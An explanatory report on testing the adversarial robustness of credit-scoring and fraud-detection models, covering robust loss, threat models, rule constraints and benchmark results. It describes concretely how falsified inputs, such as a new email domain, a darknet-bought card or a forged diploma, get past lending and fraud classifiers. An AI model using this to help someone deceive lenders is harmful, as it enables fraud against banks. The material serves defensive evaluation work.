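# Showing that opaque predictive models are robust to adversarial manipulation

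## What adversarial robustness means and what would show it

Adversarial robustness is a predictive model's ability to keep giving the right output when someone deliberately alters its input. The topic belongs to both machine learning and computer security, and it matters wherever someone could gain from a model's mistake.

*PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) gives an example from credit scoring. It uses a random forest (a model that pools the outputs of many decision trees, here ten) trained on the German Credit dataset, a public set of 1,000 loan records with 20 fields each. For a 22-year-old applicant who wanted to borrow 1,858 marks, the model put the probability of default at 0.63, above the 0.5 threshold for predicting default. A search program then changed only the applicant's savings, from under 100 marks to a higher bracket, and the probability fell to 0.46. This doubled the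 predicted odds of repayment and raised the applicant's credit score from 588 to 603. Naming a guarantor instead would have lowered the probability to 0.47. The program found these changes without using any information about the forest's internal workings. It submitted altered records, read the outputs and kept the alterations that helped. It reversed the model's prediction on all 400 test records, changing 2.35 fields on average.

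Hashemi and Fathi present such results as advice to customers, who are told they will qualify if they save more. An applicant who does save more is presumably a somewhat better risk, so the lender has no reason to object, but one who falsely claims to have saved more is as likely to default as before. The search is the same in both cases. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) starts from the dishonest case, in which a customer facing rejection enters false information to get the loan. Economists have also studied the problem in the field. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in Kenya, with 1,557 people and a smartphone app modelled on digital lenders, that tested scoring rules designed to keep working when people change their behaviour in response.

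Research on adversarial attacks began before the recent attention to deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, dates its start to 2004, when the targets were spam filters. Early work by Dalvi and colleagues, among others, showed that a few carefully chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear filter, as *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) summarises. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear models would resist such attacks. But Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017, used gradients (the direction in which to move each input value to change the output fastest) to get malicious PDF files past detectors, including neural networks. At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing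 properties of neural networks*, found barely visible changes that made image classifiers fail on every image they tried, and named such inputs "adversarial examples". A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation and a way to produce the examples with little computation. Theorists are still studying the question, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

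### Two meanings of "black box"

Writers on this subject use "black box" both for a model that nobody can understand and for one whose internals a particular person cannot access. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses the term both ways. It describes ensembles of classifiers as having a "black-box nature" because they are difficult to audit, and it calls an attacker who lacks access to the model a "black-box" attacker. This report uses separate terms. An *opaque model* is a learned model whose reasons for an output people cannot read off, even when they have its parameters. A tester or attacker with *query-only access* can only submit inputs and see outputs, while one with *full access* also has the parameters and can compute gradients.

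Whether someone can understand a model is a separate question from whether they have access to it. A bank's own validation team may have every parameter of a neural network and still be unable to explain why it rejected an applicant. A school may rent a ten-line scorecard through a web service, which the vendor can easily understand but the school can't inspect.

The most natural way to check a model is to follow its reasoning and see where a liar could exploit it. Opacity rules this out and leaves testing and proof, and access to the model determines which tests and proofs are available. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) considers a user who has bought a predictor from a third party and can only query it. This user needs one query to find out whether the model errs on a labelled case, but may need a great many to find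 out whether some alteration of that case would fool it. Withholding the parameters is also a weak defence, since the German Credit search worked without them.

### Robust loss

The exact definition needs one ingredient from outside the model, a list of what the attacker may do. For an input $x$, the *permitted set* $U(x)$ contains every altered version of $x$ that the attacker can submit, along with $x$ itself. Write $h$ for the model and $y$ for the correct label. Ashtiani and colleagues, following common usage, define the *robust loss* as

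$$\ell^{U}(h,x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } z\in U(x) \text{ has } h(z)\neq y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The loss is 1 if the model is wrong on any point in the permitted set $U(x)$. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered, within the stated limits, so that the model gives a wrong or more favourable output. *Robust accuracy* is the share of cases with a loss of 0, meaning the model is right on every point in the permitted set.

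A case incurs the loss if the model gets the unaltered input $x$ wrong, or if some $z$ in $U(x)$ receives a different output from $x$, meaning that $x$ lies close to the model's decision boundary. Ashtiani and colleagues call these two regions the error region and the margin area. The expected robust loss is the probability that a case falls in at least one of them. A case may lie in both, so if a model errs on 10% of applicants and 15% are near the boundary, the robust loss is between 15% and 25%. Separating the two is useful in practice because estimating ordinary error requires correct labels, while closeness to the boundary depends only on the model and the inputs.

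Ashtiani and colleagues themselves point out that if the correct label changes inside $U(x)$, even a flawless model has positive robust loss. In the savings example, if $U(x)$ included applicants who had truly put money aside, a model could be right to approve them and the definition would still count it as wrong. For self-reported fields, the cleanest remedy seems to be to admit only false statements into $U(x)$, so that the applicant's real prospects stay fixed. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, instead drop the requirement that the true class stay the same. They count any feasible record that achieves the attacker's goal within budget as a threat. They also doubt that "imperceptible", the usual limit for images, means much for tabular data. Nobody can say whether a payment of $201 is perceptibly different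 from one of $200, and a fraudster who gets $2,000 past the detector still gains if the change is visible.

### Noise, drift and tampered training data

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) uses "robustness" for acceptable behaviour under noise, shifts in the data, corrupted labels and deliberate attack. A noise test applies random alterations and averages the results. A drift test measures how the model performs when the population changes, for instance when next year's borrowers are poorer than this year's. Neither test includes an opponent who picks the worst alteration available, so good results on either are weak evidence that the model would withstand one.

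Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with changes chosen to cause errors, using images of handwritten digits. Random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%, while chosen changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%. They describe the failures as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an input will hardly ever hit.

The gap is smaller on loan data, but the direction of the errors distinguishes an attack from random corruption. Niewzwaag and colleagues took nearly 400,000 loans from the lending platform Lending Club and let attacks change only fields that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income and the stated purpose of the loan. For logistic regression, gradient-based attacks lowered the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the model ranks a random good loan above a random bad one) from 0.904 to 0.862, and random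 corruption of the same fields lowered it by about as much. But the attack cut the number of predicted defaults from about 17,230 to about 15,950, while random corruption raised it. A lender who looked only at the area under the curve would miss this costly difference.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. The attacks above are all evasion, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Sometimes this plants a trigger, a pattern that switches the output whenever it appears. Robust loss is defined on the finished model, regardless of how a weakness got there, so a trigger counts if the attacker can place it within $U(x)$, though it may be hard to find.

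### What an attack can show and what a proof can show

Under the definition of robust loss, a tester can show that a model is not robust on an input by finding one member of $U(x)$ with a wrong output, which anyone can check by submitting it to the model. Showing that the model is robust on that input requires ruling out every member, and a failed attack rules out only the points it tried. A long and clever search that finds nothing may reasonably raise one's confidence, but it doesn't prove robustness unless it covered all of $U(x)$. A *certificate*, a proof that no member of $U(x)$ changes the output, settles the question for that input, provided the real attacker stays within the limits that the proof assumes.

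A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, as results from Ballet and colleagues incidentally show. They trained neural networks on four credit datasets and attacked each network with several methods, using full access to the model. On the Australian Credit and Lending Club data, a one-step gradient attack succeeded on none of the test records, but an iterative gradient attack called DeepFool succeeded on 100% and 99.6% respectively against the same networks. A validator who had tried only the one-step method could have wrongly concluded that both networks were robust.

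Over a whole test set, attacks bound robust accuracy from above and proofs bound it from below. Suppose a model is right on 820 of 1,000 unaltered cases. An attack breaks 220 of those, so robust accuracy on the set is at most 60%. A proof method certifies 410 of the remainder, so it is at least 41%. On the other 190 cases nobody knows. A stronger attack can lower the ceiling and a stronger proof method can raise the floor, and the honest report gives both figures. (They describe those 1,000 cases. Carrying them over to future applicants takes the usual assumption that the sample is representative.)

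### A model simple enough to check by hand

For a linear model the ceiling and the floor meet. Take a score with three features and weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.2, and let the attacker move each feature by at most 0.1. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker raises the first feature, lowers the second and raises the third, which gains

$$0.1\times(0.8+0.5+0.2)=0.15.$$

No permitted change can raise the score by more than 0.15, because each feature is already contributing all it can. A rejected applicant whose score is 0.20 below the threshold therefore cannot get approved through permitted changes, but one who is 0.12 below can, with 0.03 to spare. The same sum gives the best attack and proves that no better one exists. This proof holds only for the stated limit on how far the features can move. If they can move by 0.14, the score can rise by 0.21, which is enough to get the first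 applicant approved.

Goodfellow and colleagues state that the largest possible shift in a linear model's score is the size of the allowed change to each feature times the sum of the absolute weights, so the damage grows with the number of features. With 300 features and weights of magnitude 0.5, changes of 0.1 can add up to a shift of 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by less than 1, so tests with random noise can make a fragile model look robust. Simple models are vulnerable too. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error once Goodfellow and colleagues applied the worst permitted change. However, anyone who has a linear model's weights can calculate how fragile it is.

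We cannot read such a sum directly from a deep network. In common designs, each internal unit passes on its signal when the signal is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the network is linear only within a region of inputs where no unit switches. The effective weights change from one region to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that original and attacked inputs lie in different linear regions, and that the network is markedly less linear along the direction of attack than along a random direction. These findings challenge Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier argument that networks fail because they behave too linearly, although attacks built on that idea work well. Because the effective weights can change within $U(x)$, the weights at $x$ are not enough to determine the network's output across the whole set. If 40 units could switch within $U(x)$,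 there are up to $2^{40}$ combinations to consider, more than a trillion.

Tree ensembles pose a similar difficulty, although they have no weights. Each tree sends an input to one leaf, and an attacker who can alter the input can reach several leaves in each tree. Adding up each tree's worst reachable leaf gives a valid bound, but it is often too pessimistic, because one tree's worst leaf may require an income above 40,000 and another's an income below 38,000. Finding the worst compatible combination requires a search, and ten trees with four reachable leaves each already give about a million candidates. Vidal and Ferry list robustness verification among the problems that are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every instance in reasonable time. They add that such problems can still be solvable in practice, and that solvers for some problems of this kind have become a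 thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

### Adversarial training

The best-known remedy is *adversarial training*, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits and cut the error on attacked inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same size, and error stayed between 86% and 90%, so the improvement came from the choice of alterations. The 17.9% was measured against only one quick attack, so robust accuracy was at most 82.1%, and a stronger attack might have reduced it much further.

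Figures from adversarially trained credit models should be read the same way. Niewzwaag and colleagues' transformer (a type of neural network), trained on gradient attacks, classified up to 89.8% of attacked loan records correctly, while the ordinary version classified 82.6% of unaltered records correctly. A model's robust accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy on unaltered inputs, since $U(x)$ contains $x$. Unless the training also raised accuracy on unaltered records by several points, the 89.8% cannot be robust accuracy. A likely explanation is that the model has learned to recognise how these attacks push records towards "fully paid", which would be of little use against an applicant who lies differently.

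## Describing the attacker, with lending and fraud models as the example

Robust accuracy depends on the permitted set $U(x)$. We choose that set using a *threat model*, a written statement of what the attacker wants and knows, what they can change, and what resources they have. A threat model that grants the attacker too much makes a sound model look fragile, while one that grants too little lets a fragile model pass. This choice matters a great deal for loan and fraud models, where researchers have reached different results on the same few public datasets because they used quite different threat models.

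### The parts of a threat model

A description of the attacker starts with their goal. A loan applicant who lies wants to be approved, so the only model error worth attacking is approving someone who should be rejected. Kireev and colleagues specify this goal by fixing the class an attack starts from and the class it has to reach. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, get a similar effect by attacking only correctly classified records from the class that someone would want to escape (for loans, the applications to reject).

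Besides access to the parameters, attackers differ in whether they can query the model and how much of the record they know. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) describe an attacker who cannot query the model before acting. This attacker trains a substitute model on whatever data is available, finds an alteration that fools the substitute, and submits it to the real model once. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy point out in *TabularBench*, a 2024 benchmark, that a credit applicant fills in some fields while the lender computes others internally. An applicant who changes one answer may not know which other inputs will change as a result.

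It is easy to forget to specify how many tries the attacker gets. Kireev and colleagues' search needs thousands of model outputs. A person applying for one mortgage will not get thousands of decisions, although a gang testing stolen cards on small purchases might get many. Developers attacking their own model can query it as often as they like. A test that allows this errs on the side of caution, but it may fail a model that real applicants couldn't fool.

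The remaining parts of the description are the changes the attacker is allowed to make, the money or effort they take, and what the attacker gains from them. Research on images usually replaces all three with a single number, the distance between the original and the altered input.

### Why a small distance is the wrong limit

The usual distances are $L_\infty$, the largest change to any one field; $L_2$, the square root of the summed squared changes; and $L_0$, the number of fields changed. In an image, every field is a colour value on the same scale, and if the distance is small enough, a person sees no difference.

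Itzhakev and colleagues note that $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ make sense only when all fields are numeric and share a scale. Loan records meet neither condition. They consider $L_0$ more useful, since the number of altered fields affects how hard an attack is to carry out in practice. Dividing each field by its standard deviation gives the fields a common unit, but equal changes in two fields can still mean very different things. If incomes have a standard deviation of 50,000, an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1 lets an applicant add 5,000 to their income but change their number of past bankruptcies by only a fraction of one.

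Limiting how far each input can change works worse for categories. Models usually receive a category as a row of columns, one per value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 elsewhere (one-hot encoding). Switching a payment card from Visa to Mastercard changes two columns by 1, so a limit of 0.1 per column forbids the switch but allows an impossible card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard.

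The choice of distance also affects the results. *TabAttackBench* (2025) reports that $L_\infty$ attacks on tabular models succeed more often than $L_2$ attacks but produce less realistic changes.

There is still a case for limiting the attacker to small changes. Simonetto and colleagues keep an $L_2$ limit, citing work with a major bank where staff check applications by hand and could catch a conspicuous change. Itzhakev and colleagues reply, in effect, that reviewers notice inconsistency rather than size. Even a modest rise in stated income looks odd if nothing else in the file fits it.

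### Writing the rules down

Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules that real records obey into four types, and their attack software reads all four:

- *Mutability*: which fields the attacker can change at all.
- *Range*: the lowest and highest value of each field.
- *Type*: whether a field takes any number, whole numbers only, or one of a list of categories.
- *Relations*: how fields depend on each other, for example that the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts.

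A rule in this scheme combines comparisons and arithmetic with "and" and "or". It can also refer to a record's original value, so a tester can require that a field only increase. The Lending Club loan dataset in TabularBench has 28 fields and nine nonlinear rules.

The loan instalment formula is the best-known of the relations. For a loan of amount $A$ at monthly interest rate $r$ over $t$ months, the monthly payment is

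$$\text{instalment}=\frac{A\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}.$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about 332. If an attacker lowers the amount to 9,500 but leaves the instalment at 332, the record is inconsistent, and a simple check can reject it before it reaches the model. To pass the check, the attacker must also lower the instalment to about 316.

Testers record mutability as a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for each field the attacker can change and a 0 for every other field. At every step, the attack multiplies its proposed change by the mask, so fields marked 0, such as a credit bureau's entries, stay the same. A *feasible attack* is an altered record that changes the model's output and satisfies all the rules.

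A tester can apply the rules after the attack or during it. Applying them afterwards means attacking freely and discarding the invalid results. This takes little effort, but almost any independent change to the amount, rate or term violates an equality such as the instalment formula. Few results are therefore valid, and the tester learns little except that the attack ignored the rules. To apply the rules during the attack, the tester repairs the record after each step, for instance by recomputing the instalment, so that the search stays close to valid records.

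Written rules miss dependencies that are only tendencies, such as the link between income and occupation. Itzhakev and colleagues fit regression models that adjust the dependent fields whenever the attack changes the fields they depend on. They then compare the altered record with genuine records of the class the attacked model now assigns to it, reasoning that a fake good borrower should resemble real good borrowers. If a lender runs checks of this kind, a permitted set built from formal rules alone is probably too large.

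### Threat models based on cost and profit

Kireev and colleagues replace distance with money. Let $F(x)$ be the feasible versions of a record and $c(x,x')$ what it costs the attacker to turn $x$ into $x'$. With a budget $\varepsilon$, the permitted set is

$$U(x)=\{x'\in F(x): c(x,x')\le\varepsilon\}.$$

In their experiments, an attack's total cost is the sum of the costs of changing each field, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. For IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of about 590,000 online card transactions, they let the attacker change three fields. Disguising the type of device with software costs 10 cents, switching to a new email domain costs 20 cents in time and effort, and buying a different type of payment card on a darknet market costs about $20.

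Across three models, an attacker with $10 could flip an average of 45% of the correctly classified test cases, and one with $30 could flip an average of 57%. At these prices, a new card costs more than $10, so the attacker with $10 can change only the device and the email domain, which together cost 30 cents.

The loan experiment uses Home Credit, a dataset of some 300,000 home-loan applications, and treats 28 of 33 fields as open to manipulation. Changing the hour of the application costs 10 cents, a new phone number $10, putting a friend's car in the applicant's name for a few weeks $100, and a forged diploma $1,000. External credit scores get a formula of their own, based on "piggybacking", in which someone with an excellent record shares a credit account for a fee. Each round is assumed to move the score halfway to the maximum of 1, so getting from $x$ to $x'$ takes

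$$n=\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

rounds, at an illustrative $10,000 each. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one round, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the second step is a fifth the size of the first.

Many of these costs are guesses, but the defender only needs lower bounds. If the estimated cost never exceeds the true cost, the defender's tests cover every record that a real attacker can afford. An estimate that is too high can leave some of those records untested.

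Attackers spend more when they have more to gain. If success with record $x$ is worth $g(x)$ and the attacker wants a profit of at least $\tau$, the budget is $g(x)-\tau$, which varies from record to record. For example, a $20 card is worth buying for a $2,000 transaction but not for a $15 one. Kireev and colleagues suggest also subtracting the expected loss from getting caught, which treats conspicuousness as a monetary cost.

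This matters for defence because adversarial training with one fixed budget for every record stopped attackers who stayed within that budget but, on Home Credit, hardly helped against profit-seekers. One setting even raised their profit. Training that gave more protection to larger loans worked better. In its loosest setting, which allowed attackers a profit of up to a million dollars, it cut the attackers' success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy.

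The Home Credit profits, which average $400,000 to $600,000 per successful attack, are based on counting the entire loan as gain. That fits a fraudster who disappears with the money, but it overstates what an applicant gains by exaggerating their income and then repaying the loan.

The simplest defence is to blank out every field that the attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues use it as a baseline that any more sophisticated defence has to beat on accuracy. For detecting automated Twitter accounts, it lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. For card fraud, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, and for home loans from 68.0% to 55.6%, where guessing gets 50%. Under their assumptions, an attacker can falsify much of the information that predicts repayment in the home loan dataset.

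### Gaming a model and improving one's position

Economists and computer scientists study a milder version of the problem, called *strategic classification*, in which the people being scored respond to the rule in their own interest but are not treated as adversaries. Kireev and colleagues add that this work usually assumes a favourable decision is worth the same to everyone.

Suppose a lender approves scores of 600 and above, an approval is worth $300 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $10 to fake. Applicants with true scores from 570 to 599 will fake the points they need. The lender can foresee this and raise the cutoff to 630. An applicant with a true score of 599 would then have to spend $310 and gives up, so the lender again approves only applicants with true scores of 600 or more. But this robustness costs some qualified borrowers money. An applicant with a true score of 600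 now has to spend $300 on faking to get a loan that would have required no faking if everyone were honest.

Now suppose the $10 goes toward paying off debt instead. The lender should welcome this change, as it should when an applicant really does save more, but the model's output would be the same if the change were faked. A threat model should therefore list the actions that could change each field, as well as the fields themselves. "Income rises by 5,000" could mean a raise, a second job or a lie. An applicant who wants to lie about income only has to state a false figure if the lender takes applicants at their word, but has to forge payslips if the lender asks for them. A lender can therefore shrink the permitted set by asking for proof, without changing the model.

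### FraudBench: one attack under different rules

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, a preprint, made the treatment of the rules the thing they varied. They used four datasets:

- CCFD, 284,807 card transactions, 0.17% of them fraudulent, with anonymised fields to which no business rules can apply.
- IEEE-CIS, with 3.5% fraud.
- Lending Club, 1,340,968 loans, of which 20% defaulted.
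- Sparkov, about 1.3 million simulated card transactions, 0.6% fraudulent.

They trained a small neural network, XGBoost (a widely used method that builds many decision trees in sequence), and an ensemble that averages the outputs of logistic regression, XGBoost and the network on each dataset.

The main attack was CAPGD, the gradient attack from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, with full access to the network, ten steps and an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1. Protocol A does not enforce the rules for valid records. Protocol B discards the invalid records from A's results. Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step, by recomputing the instalment on Lending Club and by restoring whole categories on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. Protocol C2 adds a mask that freezes the fields an attacker cannot control.

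The score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks the rare bad cases at the top. A random ranking gets a score roughly equal to the proportion of bad cases in the data. The second number is the count of feasible attacks, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset (score before attack) | A: no rules | B: filter afterwards | C1: repair at each step | C2: repair and mask |
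|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (0.308) | 0.105; 3.7 | 0.306; 3.7 | 0.105; 2,071.0 | 0.105; 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS (0.433) | 0.075; 0 | 0.433; 0 | 0.079; 93.7 | 0.412; 4.3 |
| Sparkov (0.626) | 0.005; 0 | 0.626; 0 | 0.440; 17.0 | 0.501; 13.0 |

A validator who filtered out infeasible attacks afterwards would report 3.7 feasible ones on the Lending Club model and might well approve it. An attack restricted to feasible changes found 2,832.3 against the same network within the same limit.

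The mask that freezes fields only takes options away from the attack, yet the number of valid changed predictions on Lending Club rose from 2,071.0 under C1 to 2,832.3 under C2. The increase came from a larger share of valid records. Under C1, 73.2% of the changed predictions came from valid records, which implies about 2,830 changed predictions in total. Under C2 the total is almost the same, and all of the records are valid. The mask probably stopped the attack from breaking rules that C1 does not repair, such as the one on open and total accounts, by keeping it away from those fields.

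On IEEE-CIS the mask had the opposite effect. C1 changed about 198 predictions, 93.7 of them feasibly, and C2 changed 4.3. Here the attack had relied on fields that belong to the payment company. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with the fields the model relies on. That seems right, and a bank can check the overlap before running any attack.

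### How far the FraudBench figures carry

The contrast between B and C on Lending Club is too large to be an accident of sampling. The individual numbers deserve more suspicion.

The attack's goal is loosely defined. The procedure takes a labelled test record and counts any changed prediction, whether or not the borrower defaulted, so some of the 2,832.3 may be sound borrowers whom the attack made look like bad ones. Others may not involve lies, because borrowers can change the loan amount, and somebody who asks for 9,500 instead of 10,000 really is asking for less. The network was also weak before the attack. It scored 0.308, where random ranking gives about 0.20, and a model this weak will have many cases close to its threshold. Niewzwaag and colleagues' much stronger logistic regression lost far less under a similar mask.

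The limit of 0.1 also prevents the attack from changing any category. With categories coded as 0 and 1, the attack can only lower the true category to 0.9 and raise another to 0.1. The repair step then picks the largest value, which is always the original category. On IEEE-CIS, this rules out switching the device, email domain or card type, the three changes that Kireev and colleagues priced at 10 cents, 20 cents and $20 and found effective. The models differ, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the 4.3 is not evidence that IEEE-CIS models are safe from a fraudster who switches to another email domain.

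Protocol A is also a weak attack. The version of CAPGD that Simonetto and colleagues published repairs broken rules at each step. Hardly any of protocol A's results on Lending Club obey the rules, so the repair was presumably switched off. The 3.7 figure shows what happens when CAPGD is used carelessly.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that three runs may be too few, and that their limit on changes does not account for what an attack costs or earns. They also sampled 10% of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, which leaves about ten frauds in the CCFD test set. This is why the network's score on CCFD, 0.683 before any attack, varies by 0.189 from run to run.

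The model rankings changed mostly because protocol A compares models under attack, while protocol B compares models that are barely attacked. Both rankings come from Square Attack, which needs only queries and so works on trees. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranked first under protocol A (0.109, against 0.037 for XGBoost) and last under protocol B (0.432, against 0.548). On Lending Club, first place passed from XGBoost to the ensemble. But on all three datasets with rules, the network's protocol B score is within 0.003 of its score with no attack, so little of the attack remained after filtering. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack under C1 or C2, so the ranking a bank would want, against an attacker who respects the rules, is missing.

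XGBoost on CCFD scored very differently under two query attacks. It kept a score of 0.774 under Square Attack but fell to 0.002 under HopSkipJump, about what random ranking gives. The two attacks roughly agree on the other datasets where both ran, with scores of 0.037 and 0.060 on IEEE-CIS and 0.179 and 0.185 on Lending Club (the last from a single run). Square Attack had the limit of 0.1. Zeng and colleagues state no limit for HopSkipJump, and as Itzhakev and colleagues explain, attacks of this type start from a large change that already fools the model and then shrink it. Unless the testers discarded results where the change was still too large, HopSkipJump may have produced the lower score by making bigger changes. If the limits were equal, 0.774 greatly overstates the model's robustness, and if they differed, the two scores aren't directly comparable. Either way, 0.774 is not good evidence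 that the trees are robust.

Adversarial training improved the attacked network's score on the three datasets with rules, which were tested under protocol C2. The score rose from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. Adversarial training made no clear difference on CCFD. On Lending Club and IEEE-CIS, the adversarially trained network scored higher under attack than the undefended network did without any attack (0.308 and 0.433). Either the training also improved ordinary performance, or the ten-step attack no longer found weaknesses that a stronger attack would find.

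Clipping extreme values to within three standard deviations had no effect on Lending Club and made results worse on the other datasets. It was unlikely to help, because changing a value by a tenth of a standard deviation seldom makes it extreme. The ensemble did best on CCFD (0.794) but scored only 0.030 on IEEE-CIS and 0.093 on Sparkov.

### TabularBench and the strength of the attack

TabularBench also tests models on Lending Club, using five neural network designs and a stronger attack called CAA. CAA runs CAPGD first and, where that fails, a slower evolutionary search that repeatedly combines and alters records, keeping the best. The attack succeeds only if the altered record satisfies all the rules. It targets loans that the model should reject, so the percentages below are the share of those loans that the model rejects.

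| Design | Ordinary training: unaltered | Ordinary training: attacked | Adversarial training: unaltered | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Before any attack, the five designs with ordinary training are within about three points of each other in accuracy, so a bank choosing on accuracy would have no reason to avoid the ones that collapse under attack. Adversarial training prevented the collapse in two of them but ruined two others, and TabNet then rejected none of the loans it should have rejected. A supervisor therefore learns little from a bank's statement that it used adversarial training unless the bank also gives the figures for that model.

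Simonetto and colleagues also report that testers overestimate robustness when their attacks ignore the rules. This happens when invalid records count as failures, as in TabularBench, because an attack that ignores the rules then nearly always fails. If invalid records count as successes, testers underestimate robustness, since an attacker without rules has more options.

An attack can also respect the rules and still fail. CPGD, an earlier gradient attack that takes the rules into account, did not lower the accuracy of any of the five designs on Lending Club. CAPGD, which has better step sizes and the repair step, lowered RLN's accuracy from 68.3% to 0.2%. The most effective attack also depends on the model. The evolutionary search reduced TabTransformer's accuracy to 10.7%, compared with 27.1% for CAPGD, but CAPGD reduced VIME's accuracy to 2.6%, compared with 24.1% for the evolutionary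 search.

The adversarially trained TabTransformer's 70.3% is among the better results for a credit model, but it is only an upper bound on the model's robustness. The attack was limited to an $L_2$ distance of 0.5, so the result applies better to many small falsehoods than to one large one.

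## Testing a model by attacking it

To test a model by attacking it, the tester searches the permitted set $U(x)$ for a record that the model gets wrong. The set is usually too large to check in full, so the tester needs a way to choose which changes to try. The available methods depend mainly on the tester's access to the model.

### Following the gradient

A tester with full access starts by choosing a *loss* $L(x,y)$, a number that rises as the model's output for input $x$ moves away from the correct answer $y$. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to $y$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The tester then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how fast the loss rises as each field of $x$ increases.

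The most popular attack of this type is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the form that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give for an $L_\infty$ limit, it repeats the step

$$x_{k+1}=\text{Proj}_{U(x)}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x_k,y))\big).$$

The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, 0 or −1, so every field with a nonzero gradient moves by the step size $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection, Proj, then moves the result to the nearest point of $U(x)$. For example, with steps of 0.04, a field that starts at 0.50 and can move by at most 0.10 goes to 0.54, 0.58 and then 0.60, because 0.62 is outside the limit. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the field reverses direction, which a one-step attack can't do. Testers usually run PGD several times from random starting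 points, since a single run can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

Running PGD for longer does not necessarily make it stronger. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that its loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that tiny steps give no better final result. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps twice as large as the perturbation limit to explore the whole permitted set. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stalled, then resumes from the best point so far. Across 43 image models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under PGD with the best fixed step size and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching from cross-entropy to a different loss lowered it to 48.53%,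 so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

### Attacking without the gradient

A tester who sees only the model's scores can estimate the gradient by moving each input slightly up and down in turn and comparing the scores. This takes two queries per input, so each estimate would take 56 queries for the 28 fields of the Lending Club data and 6,144 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values.

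Square Attack changes a random square patch of the image, keeps the change if the loss rises, and tries again, all without estimating the gradient. Hashemi and Fathi used similar trial and error to search German Credit records. The square shape probably doesn't help on loan records, because neighbouring columns are no more related than distant ones.

The HopSkipJump attack needs only the model's output labels. It starts from a record that already gets the output the attacker wants, such as an approved application, and repeatedly halves the gap between that record and the attacker's original record until it locates the model's decision boundary. It then queries the model with small random variations of the boundary point to work out which way the boundary faces, and moves along the boundary towards the original record. Locating the boundary to one part in a thousand takes about ten queries,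 so twenty rounds with 100 variations each would take about 2,200 queries. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that label-only attacks are much slower than attacks that use scores, but that a defence is less likely to block them by accident.

Itzhakev and colleagues' attacker uses a transfer attack, finding an input that fools a substitute model and then submitting it to the real one. This can work because inputs that fool one model often fool another, even if the two have different designs and training data.

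| Attack | What it needs | Queries per case |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | Parameters | None to the deployed system; often 100 or more gradient steps on a copy |
| Square Attack | Scores | 5,000 in the standard image test |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Usually many more than with scores |
| Transfer | A substitute model | None before the final submission |

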